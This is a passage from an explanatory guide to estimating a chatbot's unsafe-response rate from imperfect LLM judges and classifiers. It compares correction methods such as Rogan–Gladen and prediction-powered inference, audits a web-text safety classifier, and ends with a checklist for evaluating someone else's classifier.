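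- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing, so the corrected rate was zero or less, but human review had confirmed 23 defects. Nobody had measured the judge's specificity.

A corrected rate of exactly zero can therefore mean that the judge could not measure the rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the rate that makes the labels most probable within set limits. This method can rule out impossible answers but can't make up for missing labels.

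*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of defect patterns the judge detected, while its flagged share is a share of single conversation turns. The study therefore treats its correction, which multiplied the reported rate by three to six, as a rough illustration.

The retailer has a better option than estimating specificity, because it can read some of the flagged responses:

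unsafe rate = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

If reviewers read 500 of the judge's 12,000 flagged responses and find 84 unsafe, precision is about 17% and the estimated unsafe rate is again about 0.25%, but the interval narrows from between zero and 0.74% to between 0.21% and 0.30%. This estimate still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80. If sensitivity were really 0.60, the unsafe rate would be 0.34%.

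### When the correction makes things worse

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction that covers uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged share. It also works out how to divide the human labels between safe and unsafe responses. By its variance formula, the retailer should have almost 100 safe labels for every unsafe one, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. The retailer's reference set has about 100 unsafe responses and 300 safe ones, which is good for measuring sensitivity but is the wrong balance for this correction.

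They then ask whether the judge is worth using, since a team with human labels could just count the unsafe responses among them. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' responses, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The correction helps most when the true rate is near 50%, but the retailer's rate is near zero. If the retailer's human-labelled responses were chosen at random, the corrected estimate would have about 6.5 times the variance of a plain count.

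Comparing two chatbots is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the common shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct several models' scores. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

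This happened because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error, including the error from using one model's rates for another. A low value is therefore a useful warning sign, but a high value doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates looked similar for both, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

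The retailer could make this mistake after updating its chatbot. Suppose the new version words its refusals differently, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. The unsafe rate stays at 0.25%, but the judge now flags 1.4% of responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an unsafe rate of 0.5%, so the retailer would report that its chatbot's unsafe rate had doubled.

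### Adding a few human labels to many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers label a random sample of responses, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest of the log. The estimate is:

unsafe rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the sample)

In the basic method, the weight is 1. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 random responses and find 13 unsafe (0.26%), while the judge flags 61 of the same responses (1.22%) and 1.20% of the log. The sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious responses than the log does, so the method subtracts the difference of 0.02 percentage points from 0.26%, which gives an estimate of 0.24%.

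At the retailer's base rate, the basic method makes the estimate less precise. With the judge's error rates, the estimate would have about four times the variance of the human count, because most of the judge's flags are false alarms and their number varies by chance much more than the number of unsafe responses does. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels the weight that minimises the variance. Here the weight is about 0.17, which leaves the estimate at almost exactly 0.26%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the method uses only the human labels.

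In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples even the basic method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using human labels for a random tenth of the data. The 90% confidence intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

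PPI++ clearly performed best, but the judges seem to have contributed very little. A tenth of the data was 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula gives an interval no wider than about 0.26 from those votes alone. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that no judge beat human labels on the same benchmark.

The two papers recommend different methods because they make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the human labels are a random sample of the responses to be measured. Lee and colleagues allow the base rate to differ between the labelled set and the log, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Under Lee and colleagues' assumptions, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but standard prediction-powered inference is biased. A quarter of the responses in the retailer's reference set are unsafe, so the retailer would need to weight each response to account for its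 chance of selection before applying the formula above.

### How many human labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on all such methods, which combine a random sample of human labels with yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. If the estimate is unbiased, the largest share of human labels that the judge can save, even with unlimited verdicts, is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. That share is at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

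In a safety evaluation, the model's accuracy is the share of its responses that are safe, which is 99.8% for the retailer's chatbot. A judge would have to misclassify fewer than 0.2% of responses to cut the number of labels needed by more than half. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.99 misclassifies about 1%.

When unsafe responses are rare, the squared correlation is close to sensitivity × precision. For that judge, the product is 0.80 × 0.17, so using the judge would save about 13% of the human labels. The stricter classifier, with a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 48%, would save about 29%.

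The proof compares accuracy at answering and at judging, and assumes the two tasks are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can save more when judging is much easier, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. In their experiments, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also show that a high rate of agreement does not guarantee a saving or a small bias. A judge that agrees with people on 99% of responses can still misstate the unsafe rate by one percentage point, five times the retailer's true rate.

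The limit also applies only when reviewers choose responses at random. In the retailer's test, they instead read one in five flagged responses and one in 266 of the others. Reading those 4,250 responses gives an estimate of the unsafe rate about as precise as reading 9,300 random ones would. For rare harms, a classifier is more useful for choosing which responses people read than for adjusting the total afterwards.

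### An audit of "severe" web pages

A classifier's most serious category can be its least reliable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used an existing classifier, SafeLM, to find harmful documents in the web text they used to train a language model. SafeLM grades each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and gave 1% of the documents a 5. When they audited 975 of these, they confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found that 61% were benign.

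The confirmations came from Claude Opus 4.6 rather than people, so the audit compares one model's labels with another's. If Claude is too lenient, the 2.7% is too low. The remaining 36% or so received grades from 2 to 4, so the classifier was more often right about whether a document was harmful than about how harmful it was. But many of the false positives are hard to defend, such as source code, records of who owns a web domain, and safety data sheets. A safety data sheet lists a chemical's hazards and how to handle it, much as the retailer's chatbot does when it gives good advice.

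Low precision did little damage in that project. Minder and colleagues used the flags to decide which documents would get a short comment about values, so a false alarm only added an unnecessary comment to a harmless page. Low precision would matter much more if someone used the flags to report that 1% of web pages were severely harmful. By Claude's grades, the pages that SafeLM correctly called severe make up only about 0.03% of the total.

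Minder and colleagues also audited 1,000 documents with a grade of 3 or 4, and Claude raised only three of them to 5. They acknowledge that the audit would have missed any harmful pages that SafeLM graded below 3, because it included no documents with those grades.

### Judging someone else's classifier

A team considering another organisation's classifier can start by running it on 10,000 random responses from its own log and reading everything it flags. At a claimed specificity of 99%, there should be about 100 false alarms, which take less than two hours to read. If there are 500, the claim does not hold for this chatbot. Sensitivity is harder to check, so the team has to rely more on the developer's measurement.

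Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether a rate is raw or corrected, give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and say which kinds of chance variation the intervals cover. When the error rates look bad, evaluators should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. The table adds questions about the data and the labels.

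| Question | Signs of a problem |
|---|---|
| Where did the test responses come from? | One generator wrote both the training and the test data, or a random split put near-copies in both |
| Who labelled them? | Only models labelled the "gold standard", or reviewers could see the classifier's verdict |
| What did the labels apply to? | People labelled prompts or whole conversations, but the developer makes claims about responses |
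| Which policy did the labellers follow? | There are no written rules, or "unsafe" covers different harms from the buyer's policy |
| How many unsafe responses did the test contain? | A sensitivity of 95% rests on 20 cases, so the true figure could be 76% |
| What was the base rate? | Precision is high on a test set that is half unsafe, with no figure for ordinary traffic |
| Did anyone look for misses? | Reviewers read only flagged responses, or found "no misses" in a sample of unknown size |
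| How did the developer choose the threshold? | The developer tuned it on the test set, or reports only AUROC |
| Does every harm category have its own result? | There is one average, or some categories have only a handful of cases |
| Is the reported unsafe rate raw or corrected? | The report gives no error rates, or a corrected rate is exactly zero |
| Which chatbot did the developer use to measure the error rates? | The same error rates serve for every chatbot and every version |
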